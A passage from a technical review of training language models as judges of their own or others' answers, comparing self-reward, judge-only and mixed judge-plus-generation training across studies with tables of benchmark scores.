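*Soft-SVeRL* adds three things to prevent the collapse. The judge votes several times on each checklist item, which makes the reward less noisy. It also trains on examples with known labels, and later on recent responses that its own votes have labelled. Finally, a penalty discourages yes votes on responses that failed at least one item. The full objective is

J = J_gen + λᵥ·J_ver − λₚ·J_part

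where J_gen is the reward for responses, J_ver is the reward for correct verdicts, and J_part is the rate of yes votes on failed responses. The two λ values set the strength of the additions.

Suppose a prompt forbids the word "travel", a response uses it anyway, and the judge votes eight times on whether the response avoided the word. An item passes with at least six yes votes. If five votes are yes, the item fails, and the penalty makes those five mistaken votes less likely. The response doesn't become a training example for the judge on this item, because that requires at least six yes votes or at most three. If seven votes are yes, the item passes and the judge trains on its own mistake. Only the examples with known labels counteract this.

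The penalty is also imprecise because it applies to every yes vote on a failed response, including correct ones. If a failed response does have exactly three bullet points, the votes that recognised this are still penalised. This is probably why a smaller penalty worked better. With known labels and three votes per item, the IFEval score was 74.8% when λₚ was 0.5 and 75.6% when it was 0.1. Training on recent responses brought it to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three brought it to 77.0%.

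The measures turned a loss into a gain of about 3 points, but those runs lasted only 100 steps. The collapse took up to 400, so the runs were too short to show that the model would have stayed stable. The gain is also small compared with the 10.3 points gained over 500 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The measures also include training the judge on known labels, which self-reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

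A more cautious approach uses the model's verdicts only where they help. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3 models on mathematics without an answer key. By default, they treat the most common answer among the model's samples as correct. They found that using the model's verdicts instead gave better labels only when the vote for that answer was weak, with an advantage of up to about 5 points.

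The method chooses a label for each problem based on how much the model's sampled answers agree. If they largely agree, the majority answer becomes the label, and the judge also trains on it. If agreement is middling, the majority answer becomes the label without any judging. If agreement is low, the judge chooses among the most common answers, and the model skips the problem when none of them passes. Averaged over six benchmarks, this raised pass@1 by 9.8 points over training on the majority vote alone. The method also rewards variety in the solutions, so the gain can't all be attributed to the judge's verdicts.

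### Proofs

The case for using a judge as the reward is stronger for mathematical proofs, because a proof has no final answer for a program to compare. Two proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common, and a flawed proof ends with the same statement as a sound one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore trains a judge on proofs that human experts have scored, and uses the judge's scores to reward the generator. The generator must also assess its own proof, and part of its reward depends on the accuracy of that assessment, so reporting an error earns a higher reward than claiming that a flawed proof is complete.

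The standard for a good proof thus comes from people, unlike in naive self-reward. The second judge, which checks the first one's criticisms, also needs human ratings. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* tried to imitate that second judge with GPT-5.2 on problems that have final answers. The substitute judge had little effect on the feedback loop, but this is weak evidence about proofs because both the judge and the kind of task were different.

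### What a generator inherits from its judge

Training against a fixed judge can teach a model something wrong even if the judge stays accurate on average. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked which of a judge's errors carry over to questions outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%. Each run used 750 training questions and lasted 120 steps.

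A judge's errors about individual answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On the training questions, each judge accepted wrong answers from the model it was used to train 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the model had memorised particular wrong answers that its judge accepted. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

When a judge is wrong about a whole kind of question, its errors affect how the trained model answers other questions of that kind. Llama's training set included questions about twelve capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that the model already knew. A strict judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, but still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the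 words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten them.

To show that those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of another strict judge and changed only its verdicts on the twelve capitals. When none of the twelve were rejected, Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals that it knew and hadn't trained on. It refused 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all twelve were. It even refused most of the capitals that its judges would have accepted. The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, because the model refused less on other kinds of question.

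Adding more judges didn't help, because they made the same mistakes. A majority vote of five judges from different developers still removed 85% of the known former-state capitals for one model and 95% for the other. Unlike the shared mistakes discussed earlier, these end up in the generator.

By contrast, a judge's knowledge hardly transferred to the models trained with it. Models trained with the answer key or with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, were no better at deciding which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed. The judge's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. These questions test recall, and reward cannot supply a fact the model lacks. The result may therefore not carry over to mathematics, where a model can learn a better method.

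Yue and Vance then tried a form of self-reward that worked. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer counted as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the trained models scored 0.2 points out of 100 below models trained with the real answer key. They also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals.

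Unlike the judge in *Soft-SVeRL*, this vote is fixed before training, so later updates can't make it more lenient, but it can be wrong from the start. On one of the six combinations, Qwen was so overconfident that its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. The model then learned to answer nearly everything and scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Raising the cutoff from 20 to 27 solved the problem, but finding the right cutoff requires a sample of questions with known answers.

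## Does training only as a judge improve generation?

In judge-only training, the model gets no reward for solving problems, so any increase in its pass@1 has to come from the judge training.

Training a model only as a judge is not guaranteed to improve its generation, because a model can in principle judge answers perfectly and still be unable to solve anything. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for judges that score an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began. The score is β·ln(π/π₀), where π is the answer's probability under the model now, π₀ is its probability before training, and β is a constant. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, and training doubles this while making every wrong answer very slightly less probable. The right answer now scores β·ln 2, or about 0.69β, and every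 wrong answer scores just below zero, so the judge always scores the right answer highest. But the model would still need about 500 million attempts, on average, to write the right answer once.

The proof doesn't cover judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so experiments are needed to test whether they improve at solving problems.

### Four experiments with reinforcement learning

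A good experiment tests how well the same model generates answers before training, after judge-only training, and after generation training. Comparing the judge-trained model with the untrained one shows whether judge training helps at all, and comparing it with the generation-trained one shows whether it helps as much as practice at solving.

Three of the four experiments come from Chen and colleagues, Duo and colleagues, and *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*. The fourth comes from *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy when they solve problems themselves. Each study used its own set of benchmarks, so the averages are only comparable within a row.

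| Study and model | Before training | Judge-only training | Generation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | not in the main results | 21.7% | 20.2% |
| Chen, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | not in the main results | 29.5% | 28.5% |
| Chen, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not in the main results | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Second-order rollout, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1% | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Second-order rollout, Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3% | 21.7% | 40.4% |
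| Second-order rollout, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| Second-order rollout, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 20.1% | 37.9% |
| Second-order rollout, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Duo, Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 74.0% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| Duo, Qwen3-30B-A3B, other subjects | 74.5% | 77.8% | 73.7% |
| Ruan, Qwen3-4B, code | 44.8% | 44.5% | 45.7% |

Judge-only training raised the average in seven of the eight rows that have a starting score. It helped less than generation training in most rows, and far less in the second-order rollout experiments.

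The studies also trained their judges in different ways.

| Study | Candidates | Length of training | Output limit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | The model's own, new at every step | 1,000 steps for each kind of training | 10,240 tokens |
| Second-order rollout | Fixed before training | 10 passes through the data | 4,096 tokens |
| Duo | Fixed before training, from two models | 145 steps of judging, 250 of generation | 65,536 tokens |
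| Ruan | Fixed before training, from another model | One pass, about 180 steps | 16,000 tokens, later 32,000 |

### The missing starting scores

Chen and colleagues conclude that judge-only training improves generation about as much as generation training does, but their main results don't include scores for the untrained models. Without those, equal scores after training could mean that both kinds of training helped equally or that neither helped.

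The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), published by the models' developers, gives scores for all three models on MATH, the larger collection of competition problems from which MATH500 comes.

| Model | Untrained (MATH) | Judge-only (MATH500) | Generation training (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 65.9% | 65.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.5% | 74.7% | 70.9% |

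In this comparison, judge-only training changed each model's score by no more than a point, while generation training made the scores worse by 1.5, 6.3 and 4.6 points.

The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different prompts and answer checkers, and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. A second measurement makes the result look slightly worse for judge training. *VeriThinker*, by a different Chen (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), tested the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500 itself, at the same sampling temperature. It scored 78.6%, 3.9 points above the judge-trained model.

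For the smallest model, there is some evidence that judge training did help. Chen and colleagues tested it before and after training with a majority vote among its answers:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Judge-only | Generation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 52.2% | 55.2% | 54.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4% | 25.8% | 23.4% |
| Minerva | 14.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

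Judge-only training raised scores by 2 to 3 points on the three larger benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a single problem is worth 3.3% of the score. These are voting scores, not pass@1, but Chen and colleagues also report that this model's ordinary accuracy rose during judge-only training.

Voting usually raises scores, but the untrained model scored only 52.2% with voting in Chen and colleagues' test, while its developers report 55.2% without it. The test may therefore underrate the untrained model, perhaps because the model often failed to present its answers in the form the checker expected. If so, some of the gain could come from learning to follow a format, since a model trained as a judge may also have to state its verdict in a fixed form.

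Judge-only training probably helped the smallest model a little. For the two larger models, the best available evidence suggests little or no change on MATH500, and there are no published starting scores for the other five benchmarks. Judge-only training seems to have matched generation training here mainly because generation training achieved so little.

### Why the generation baseline was weak

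Generation training doesn't normally lower a model's score on MATH500. In the second-order rollout experiments, it raised the score of a Qwen2.5-7B base model, without Qwen's instruction training, from 55.6% to 75.4% using nearly the same set of problems. Chen and colleagues' generation-trained model scored lower, at 70.9%, although it started from a stronger model. Their model did better than the second-order rollout model on the other three benchmarks that both studies used, so its training wasn't weak in every respect.

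Answer length may be part of the reason. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model used 2,437 tokens per answer after generation training, compared with 783 after judge-only training. On AIME 2024, it averaged 7,053 tokens after generation training and 1,575 after judge-only training. The limit was 10,240 tokens, so many of the longer model's answers probably were cut off before they reached a result, which rarely happens to the judge-trained model.

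Averaged over six benchmarks, Chen and colleagues' judge-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as their generation-trained one (1,152 against 4,458). *VeriThinker* gives the untrained model's average length on MATH500 as 635 tokens, which is slightly shorter than after judge-only training. The difference therefore seems to come almost entirely from generation training, which made the answers about four times as long, and not from judge training making them shorter. The gap was smaller in the other two models, where the judge-trained version used about 41% fewer tokens with 3 billion parameters and 24% fewer with 1.5 billion.

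### Larger gains from lower starting scores

The second-order rollout experiments include scores from before training, so the gains from judge-only training can be measured. All five models improved on all five benchmarks. The average gain was between 5.1 and 8.4 points, compared with 15.1 to 27.1 points from generation training. Judge-only training produced between a quarter and a little under half of the gain from generation training.

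These starting scores need some care too. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5, to teach it the format of a critique. The scores labelled "before training" come from after this step, and for the smaller Qwen models they are strikingly low. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems from Cobbe and colleagues, shows this best:

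| Model | Published score | Start of reinforcement learning | Judge-only | Generation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.5% | 14.6% | 25.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.1% | 29.4% | 50.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4% | 77.9% | 83.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.5% | 84.2% | 87.6% | 92.0% |

The published scores are from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, where the three Qwen base models had four worked examples in the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 79.1% of the problems that way. In the second-order rollout experiments, it started at 29.4%, and judge-only training raised its score to 50.0%. Since the model could already solve most of these problems when given examples, it didn't need to learn more mathematics to make this gain, and may only have needed to learn to answer properly without examples and put its result where the checker reads it. Even generation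 training only brought the two smaller models back to about their published scores on this benchmark.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better test because its starting score on GSM8K was within half a point of its published score. Judge-only training still raised it by 3.4 points. On MATH500, the model improved from 48.2% to 55.6%, compared with a published MATH score of 51.9%. Recovering a lost ability can't explain much of these gains, so they are some of the best evidence for transfer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is further evidence because it improved from 55.6% to 65.1% on MATH500 despite starting above its published MATH score of 49.8%.

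But even this gain looks modest compared with the gain from ordinary training. Chen and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, which scores 75.5% on MATH. After judge-only training, the base model still scored about 10 points lower. A model with that much room to improve can benefit from training that would do little for one that has already been trained extensively.

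### A gain that its authors call a failure

Duo and colleagues used a much stronger model, their fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained it as a judge on mathematics alone, then tested it on mathematics and other subjects.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge-only | Generation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.7% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.1% | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| MATH500 | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
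| HMMT February 2025 | 57.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| BeyondAIME | 55.5% | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 63.0% | 66.9% | 61.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.6% | 85.9% | 79.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 57.4% | 61.4% | 58.2% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.8% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 84.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

Duo and colleagues take these results as evidence that better judging "does not reliably translate into better generation". They compare judge-only training with their own two-stage method, which trains the model first to judge and then to solve, and reaches 79.8% on mathematics. Judge-only training scores 3.9 points lower and produces mathematics answers that are about 50% longer. On this view, the model needs practice at solving before it can use what it learned as a judge.

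Compared with the untrained model, judge-only training improved nine of the ten scores, and the tenth, on MATH500, fell by one problem out of 500. It gained 1.9 points in mathematics, nearly as much as the 2.1 points from generation training. In the other subjects it gained 3.3 points, while generation training lost 0.8. Its mathematics answers averaged about 22,400 tokens, close to the untrained model's 22,600, though the two-stage method makes them much shorter.

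Compared with the untrained model, the result is mildly positive, and this is the relevant comparison for whether judge training transfers to generation. The two-stage method is the right comparison for someone choosing how to train a model.

The gain in mathematics is small enough that it could be due to chance. On AIME 2024, the model attempted each of 30 problems ten times. With 300 attempts, a score near 86% has a standard error of up to 2 points, so random variation could explain the 1.3-point rise. Still, four of the five mathematics scores rose, and the gains in the other subjects are larger. On IFEval, the model gave about 29 more correct responses out of 541.

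Surprisingly, the gains were larger outside mathematics, even though the judge read only solutions to mathematics problems. Generation training on mathematics lowered four of the five non-mathematics scores. Practice at judging may have specialised the model less than generation training did. It may also have made the model attend more closely to a question's requirements, which would help with instructions and logic puzzles. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

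Judge-only training also took fewer updates than generation training (145 steps compared with 250). But the 145 steps don't include preparing the candidates, which required sampling about 1.8 million answers before judge training began.

### A small loss on code

Ruan and colleagues got the least encouraging result. They started with Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode and 23,069 programming problems. For judge-only training, they turned each problem into a task where the model judged a program written by another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct.

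| Benchmark | Before training | Judge-only | Generation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| BigCodeBench, full | 42.0% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 20.9% | 17.6% | 23.0% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 21.8% | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 54.2% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

After judge-only training, the average score was 0.3 points lower than before. Nearly all of the loss comes from the hard part of BigCodeBench, where the score fell by 3.3 points, or five of 148 tasks. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a model which only practises judging gets used to assessing programs instead of writing complete ones. On LiveCodeBench, judge-only training raised the score as much as generation training did. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because Ruan and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of each model to keep. Overall, judge-only training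 seems to have changed very little, but generation training raised the average by only 0.9 points.

Ruan and colleagues' outcome labels may have made it harder to learn anything useful. They labelled a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because some correct programs fail tests only by running out of time. A program that passes 25 of 30 tests therefore counts as correct, whether it is correct but slow or buggy like program C. Labelling buggy programs as correct teaches the judge to overlook rare cases, which a programmer has to get right to pass all the tests.

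Another possible problem is that most of the labels were negative. The model that wrote the candidate programs solves only 32.2% of these problems on its first attempt, so most of its programs were probably incorrect. Unless Ruan and colleagues balanced the labels, the training would have favoured a judge that rejects nearly everything.

### Learning fixed verdicts

Judge-only training can use supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *VeriThinker* trains a model on about 340,000 pairs of mathematics problems and solutions. The model learns to respond with one of two fixed sentences, one stating that every step is correct and the other that there may be mistakes. It isn't trained to write critiques or reproduce the solutions.

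The method is meant to shorten the answers of reasoning models, which often keep checking their work long after finding the right result. The table gives averages over MATH500 and two years of AIME for three models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3% → 64.0% | 10,407 → 7,264 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2% → 74.3% | 9,554 → 6,327 |
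| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% → 55.5% | 10,928 → 8,265 |

Answers became 24% to 34% shorter, and average accuracy rose slightly. Three of the nine individual scores fell, none by more than 0.7 points. Shortening answers this much without losing accuracy is usually hard. Training the same models to imitate short solutions instead shortened answers by a similar amount but lowered average accuracy by about 5 to 9 points.

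Judge training seems to have removed mainly unnecessary checks. In one test, researchers took partial solutions written by the 7-billion-parameter model and measured how likely it was to continue with "Wait", a word that usually begins a check. After judge training, the model was less likely to write "Wait" when the work so far was correct, and about 1% more likely when the researchers had inserted an error, such as 3 × 7 = 27. A model trained to imitate short solutions was less likely to write "Wait" in both cases.

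The same training also raised the accuracy of three models that don't produce long reasoning. Their answers stayed at roughly the same length, so fewer wasted checks can't fully explain the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose starting score is missing from Chen and colleagues' main results, rose from 78.6% to 80.2% on MATH500. That is a gain of only eight problems, but all three models improved on both MATH500 and GSM8K, by 0.5 to 3.2 points.

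*VeriThinker* also includes a control that is very useful for interpreting results like these. A model's answers might change after any additional training on mathematical text, whether or not it learned to judge. The researchers therefore trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B again on the same problems and solutions with different responses:

- With the two sentences swapped, so that the model approved wrong solutions and rejected right ones, its answers still became much shorter.
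- Replacing the sentences with "Yes" and "No", or even with "North" and "South", also worked.
- With the sentences assigned at random, its answers did not become shorter.

The first two results show that the model only needed to learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, not what "correct" means. The result with random labels shows that reading the solutions wasn't enough, and that the model has to learn from the outcome labels, at least to give shorter answers. The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker, because accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed with any of the informative labels.

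### Imitating a stronger model's critiques

The best-known gains from learning to judge come from *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), which trained models not just to judge solutions but to reproduce GPT-4o's written critiques of them. The training data covered 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, each with a solution of uncertain quality. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the solutions to be correct, and no checker verified its judgments.

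The gains on six mathematics benchmarks were large. The last column of the table shows the best of three kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates solutions instead of critiques.

| Base model | Before training | Imitating critiques | Imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 27.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 48.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 57.1% | 50.4% |

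But a critique by a stronger model contains more than a verdict. If a solution finds only ten divisors of 60, an outcome label just marks the answer wrong, while a good critique also includes the missing divisors, 1 and 60, and the correct count, 12. A model that learns to write this critique also learns how to solve the problem.

One version of ordinary fine-tuning used GPT-4o's solutions to the same questions. Imitating GPT-4o's critiques worked better for all three models, by 3.5 to 11.8 points, so GPT-4o's knowledge isn't the only thing that helped. Seeing a flawed solution with an explanation of the flaw may teach a model more than seeing a good solution alone.

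The quality of the teacher still mattered a lot. With critiques by the weaker GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 52.0% instead of 57.1%. About 20% of a sample of 50 GPT-4o critiques contained errors, so better critiques might have produced larger gains. These results make it more plausible that learning to judge can help a model solve problems, but they don't show how much a model can learn from outcome labels without a teacher.

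This also matters for the second-order rollout experiments, whose models were trained to imitate GPT-5's critiques before reinforcement learning. Their starting scores already reflected anything they learned about solving from those critiques, so it can't account for the later gains. But the imitation may have made those gains possible by giving the models a reasonable way to criticise a solution. Chen and colleagues did not use this imitation step.

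### Why the results disagree

The results probably differ more because some models had more to gain from any training than because of anything about the judging. Judge-only training produced the largest improvements in models that initially performed far below what they could do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained extensively in mathematics, and Qwen3-30B-A3B already solved 97.4% of MATH500, so neither had as much to gain.

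Whether judge-only training looks like a substitute for generation training depends on how much generation training itself helps. In the second-order rollout experiments, generation training raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 27.1 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it apparently made the instruction-tuned version of that model 6.3 points worse on MATH500, a result that judge-only training can match without improving the model at all.

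Whether the candidates were fixed or fresh doesn't seem to explain why results differ between studies. Training on fixed candidates produced both the largest gains, in the second-order rollout experiments, and the small loss on code. In the second-order rollout experiments, fixed candidates led to better solving than fresh ones, but the model trained on fresh candidates had learned to reject everything. No experiment has compared fixed and fresh candidates under judge-only training with balanced labels for both.

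Some of the disagreement is noise from small tests. For Chen and colleagues' largest model, judge-only training scored 3.1 points higher than generation training on AIME 2024 and 6.4 points lower on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to about one and two problems. Their average gives each competition as much weight as the 500 problems of MATH500, where judge-only training scored 3.8 points higher. A different choice of benchmarks could easily have changed which kind of training came out ahead at this model size.

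A harder problem is that reinforcement learning can improve a model for reasons unrelated to what it rewards. Duo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to solve problems got better at reasoning even with spurious rewards. The same could happen when models are trained to judge, so a gain after judge-only training might have little to do with judging. Repeating the training with random outcome labels would test this, as *VeriThinker* did for supervised learning, but none of the four reinforcement learning experiments included this control. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model to try it on because its gain is among the hardest to explain in other ways.

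## Does adding judge training to generation training help?

A developer who has a checker would rarely train a model only as a judge, because the same checker can also reward correct answers. In practice, the developer chooses between using the whole training budget for solving problems and giving part of it to judging. Combined training therefore has to outperform generation training alone, not just improve on the untrained model.

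In most published comparisons it does, usually by 1 to 4 percentage points. The size of the gain depends partly on how the two kinds of practice fit together. With 1,000 training steps to spend, a developer could use any of these schedules:

- Judging first, for example with 400 steps of judging followed by 600 of solving.
- Alternating, where the model solves problems for a while, judges the answers it has just written, and then goes back to solving.
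- Mixing, where every update uses both answers and judgments.

The scores below are all pass@1, with no judging step at test time.

### Judging first

Duo and colleagues trained their version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on judging for 145 steps and then on solving for 105. They trained their comparison model on solving for all 250 steps.

| | Before training | 145 steps of judging | 145 of judging, then 105 of solving | 250 steps of solving |
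|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mathematics | 74.0% | 75.9% | 79.8% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy, other subjects | 74.5% | 77.8% | 78.1% | 73.7% |
| Tokens per answer, mathematics | 22,600 | 22,400 | 14,800 | 23,400 |
| Tokens per answer, other subjects | 9,100 | 8,500 | 9,100 | 9,800 |

In mathematics, 105 steps of training on solving after the judging stage added 3.9 points, while 250 steps without a judging stage added 2.1. Training on solving seems to have helped more when the model had already been trained to judge. Most of the advantage comes from two hard competition sets. The combined model scored 70.0% on HMMT, compared with 60.8% for the model trained only on solving, and 63.9% on BeyondAIME, compared with 58.3%. HMMT has just 30 problems, but the models attempted each one ten times. Random variation in those attempts gives the difference a standard error of less than 4 points, so the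 9.2-point gap is probably not due to sampling. A second training run could still have produced a different gap.

Outside mathematics, the combined model leads the comparison model by 4.4 points. The judging stage accounts for 3.3 of those points and the solving stage for only 0.3. The remaining 0.8 comes from the comparison model, which scored lower after training than before.

Duo and colleagues report that their method shortens mathematics answers by 42%. That figure averages the percentage cuts on five benchmarks, and a 71% cut on MATH500, where answers were already short, raises the average. Average answer length across the five fell by 37%. Answers in other subjects became only slightly shorter on average, and on the instruction-following and logic tests they became longer.

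Duo and colleagues also tried mixing judging and solving in equal parts in the first stage, followed by the usual solving stage. This version scored 79.7% in mathematics, practically the same as judging first. In other subjects it scored 75.0%, 3.1 points lower than judging first, and its answers averaged 12,400 tokens. The largest losses were on LiveCodeBench (56.4% instead of 63.9%) and on following instructions (80.4% instead of 86.4%). They suggest that the two kinds of update interfere with each other in the same stage.

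Even so, the mixed version beat generation training on both averages. It is also the closest this study comes to a repeated run. Two models trained to judge in different ways both finished about 3.6 points ahead in mathematics, so the lead probably didn't come from one lucky run, though the baseline run could have been unusually weak.

### Alternating

Chen and colleagues compared all three schedules on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each version trained for 1,000 steps, and the version that trained on judging first used the 400 and 600 split. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

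| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Judging first | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| Mixing | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |

Alternating solving and judging during training beat training on solving alone at every model size, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. At 7 billion parameters, the alternating model scored higher on five of the six benchmarks and 0.4 points lower on the other.

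The row for judging alone makes this less impressive. The best 3-billion-parameter model was trained only on judging, and judging first was no better than judging alone at 1.5 billion parameters either. If the two kinds of practice complemented each other, combining them should beat either one alone, but only alternating between them does, and only for the smallest and largest models.

Alternating training may also have come out ahead because it included fewer generation steps. Generation training appears to have made these models worse on MATH500, and alternating gave some of the 1,000 steps to judging instead. After alternating training, the three models scored 54.2%, 64.5% and 72.9% on MATH500, 1 to 3 points below the untrained models' published MATH scores. By this rough comparison, alternating didn't improve the models on these problems but did less harm than generation training alone.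 A run with fewer generation steps and no judging would have tested this explanation.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a similar schedule for a much larger model, with a judging phase that starts once the generator stops improving. The model has 560 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion of them for each token. This shows that the technique is practical at this scale and that the developer, the Chinese company Meituan, found it worth including. The model's headline results, such as 73.1% on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, can't show how much the judging phase contributed, because they come from the whole training recipe, including simulated environments in more than 20 domains. The report also isn't independent support for Chen and colleagues, because three of them work at Meituan.

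### Mixing

The most consistent gains come from *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, which mixes answering and judging in every update. At each step, the model writes five answers to each problem in a batch. It also critiques answers from a continually updated store of recent answers, half of them correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0.7 for a correct verdict.

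| Model | Solving only | Mixing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.7% | 33.9% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4% | 43.2% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 59.3% | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.9% | 40.6% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.8% | 56.0% | 2.2 |

Mixing was ahead in 24 of 25 comparisons across five models and five benchmarks, and tied in the other. Some of the differences are tiny, but chance alone would not produce such a consistent pattern. Mixing also produced better judges than judge-only training did. For Qwen2.5-7B, 78.6% of verdicts were correct after mixing, compared with 73.8% after judge-only training.

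Putting answers and critiques in the same group could help the generator even if learning to judge did not. In generation training alone, a problem on which all five answers are wrong gives no signal. Suppose the group also contains five critiques, three of them with the right verdict. The average reward is then 0.21 instead of 0, so the wrong answers get an advantage of about −0.65 and the update makes them less likely. Part of the gain may therefore come from using more of the failed attempts, which a developer could do without any judging.

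Two studies of programming avoid this complication because they don't compare the rewards for answers with the rewards for judgments. Singh and colleagues add the two objectives:

J = J_gen + λ·J_pair

J_gen rewards correct programs, J_pair rewards accurate scores for pairs of programs, and λ, the weight on judging, is 1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was trained for 150 steps. The combined version wrote four programs and four judgments per problem, while the baseline wrote eight programs. The combined version's single-attempt accuracy was higher than the baseline's by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests. These benchmarks have 279, 131 and 165 problems, so the gains are about 8, 4 and 14 problems.

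The combined version achieved this with half as much training in writing programs. It also learned from smaller groups of attempts, which are more often all correct or all wrong. On a problem the model solves half the time, this happens in 12.5% of groups of four and under 1% of groups of eight.

On CodeContests, programs scored about 6 points higher after training with pairwise judgments than after training with pointwise ones. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Sareen and colleagues in which adding pointwise judging to generation training raised first-attempt accuracy.

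Ruan and colleagues used less judge training, turning 20% of their programming problems into judging tasks while keeping the total amount of training data the same. For Qwen3-4B, the average score on their coding benchmarks was 45.7% with generation training alone and 47.2% with the mixture. For Qwen3-8B, it was 49.8% with generation training alone and 51.5% with the mixture.

The most prominent result is a gain of 2.4 points over generation training on LiveCodeBench v5, where the 4-billion-parameter model reached 59.0%. That benchmark was also used to select the models, so it isn't an independent test. But the improvement doesn't depend on it, since the average of the other four scores is still 1.2 points higher for the smaller model and almost 1.9 points higher for the larger one.

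Ruan and colleagues tried other proportions with the smaller model:

| Share of judging tasks | Average of all five scores | Average without LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.7% | 43.0% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 44.3% |
| 50% | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| 100% | 44.5% | 41.4% |

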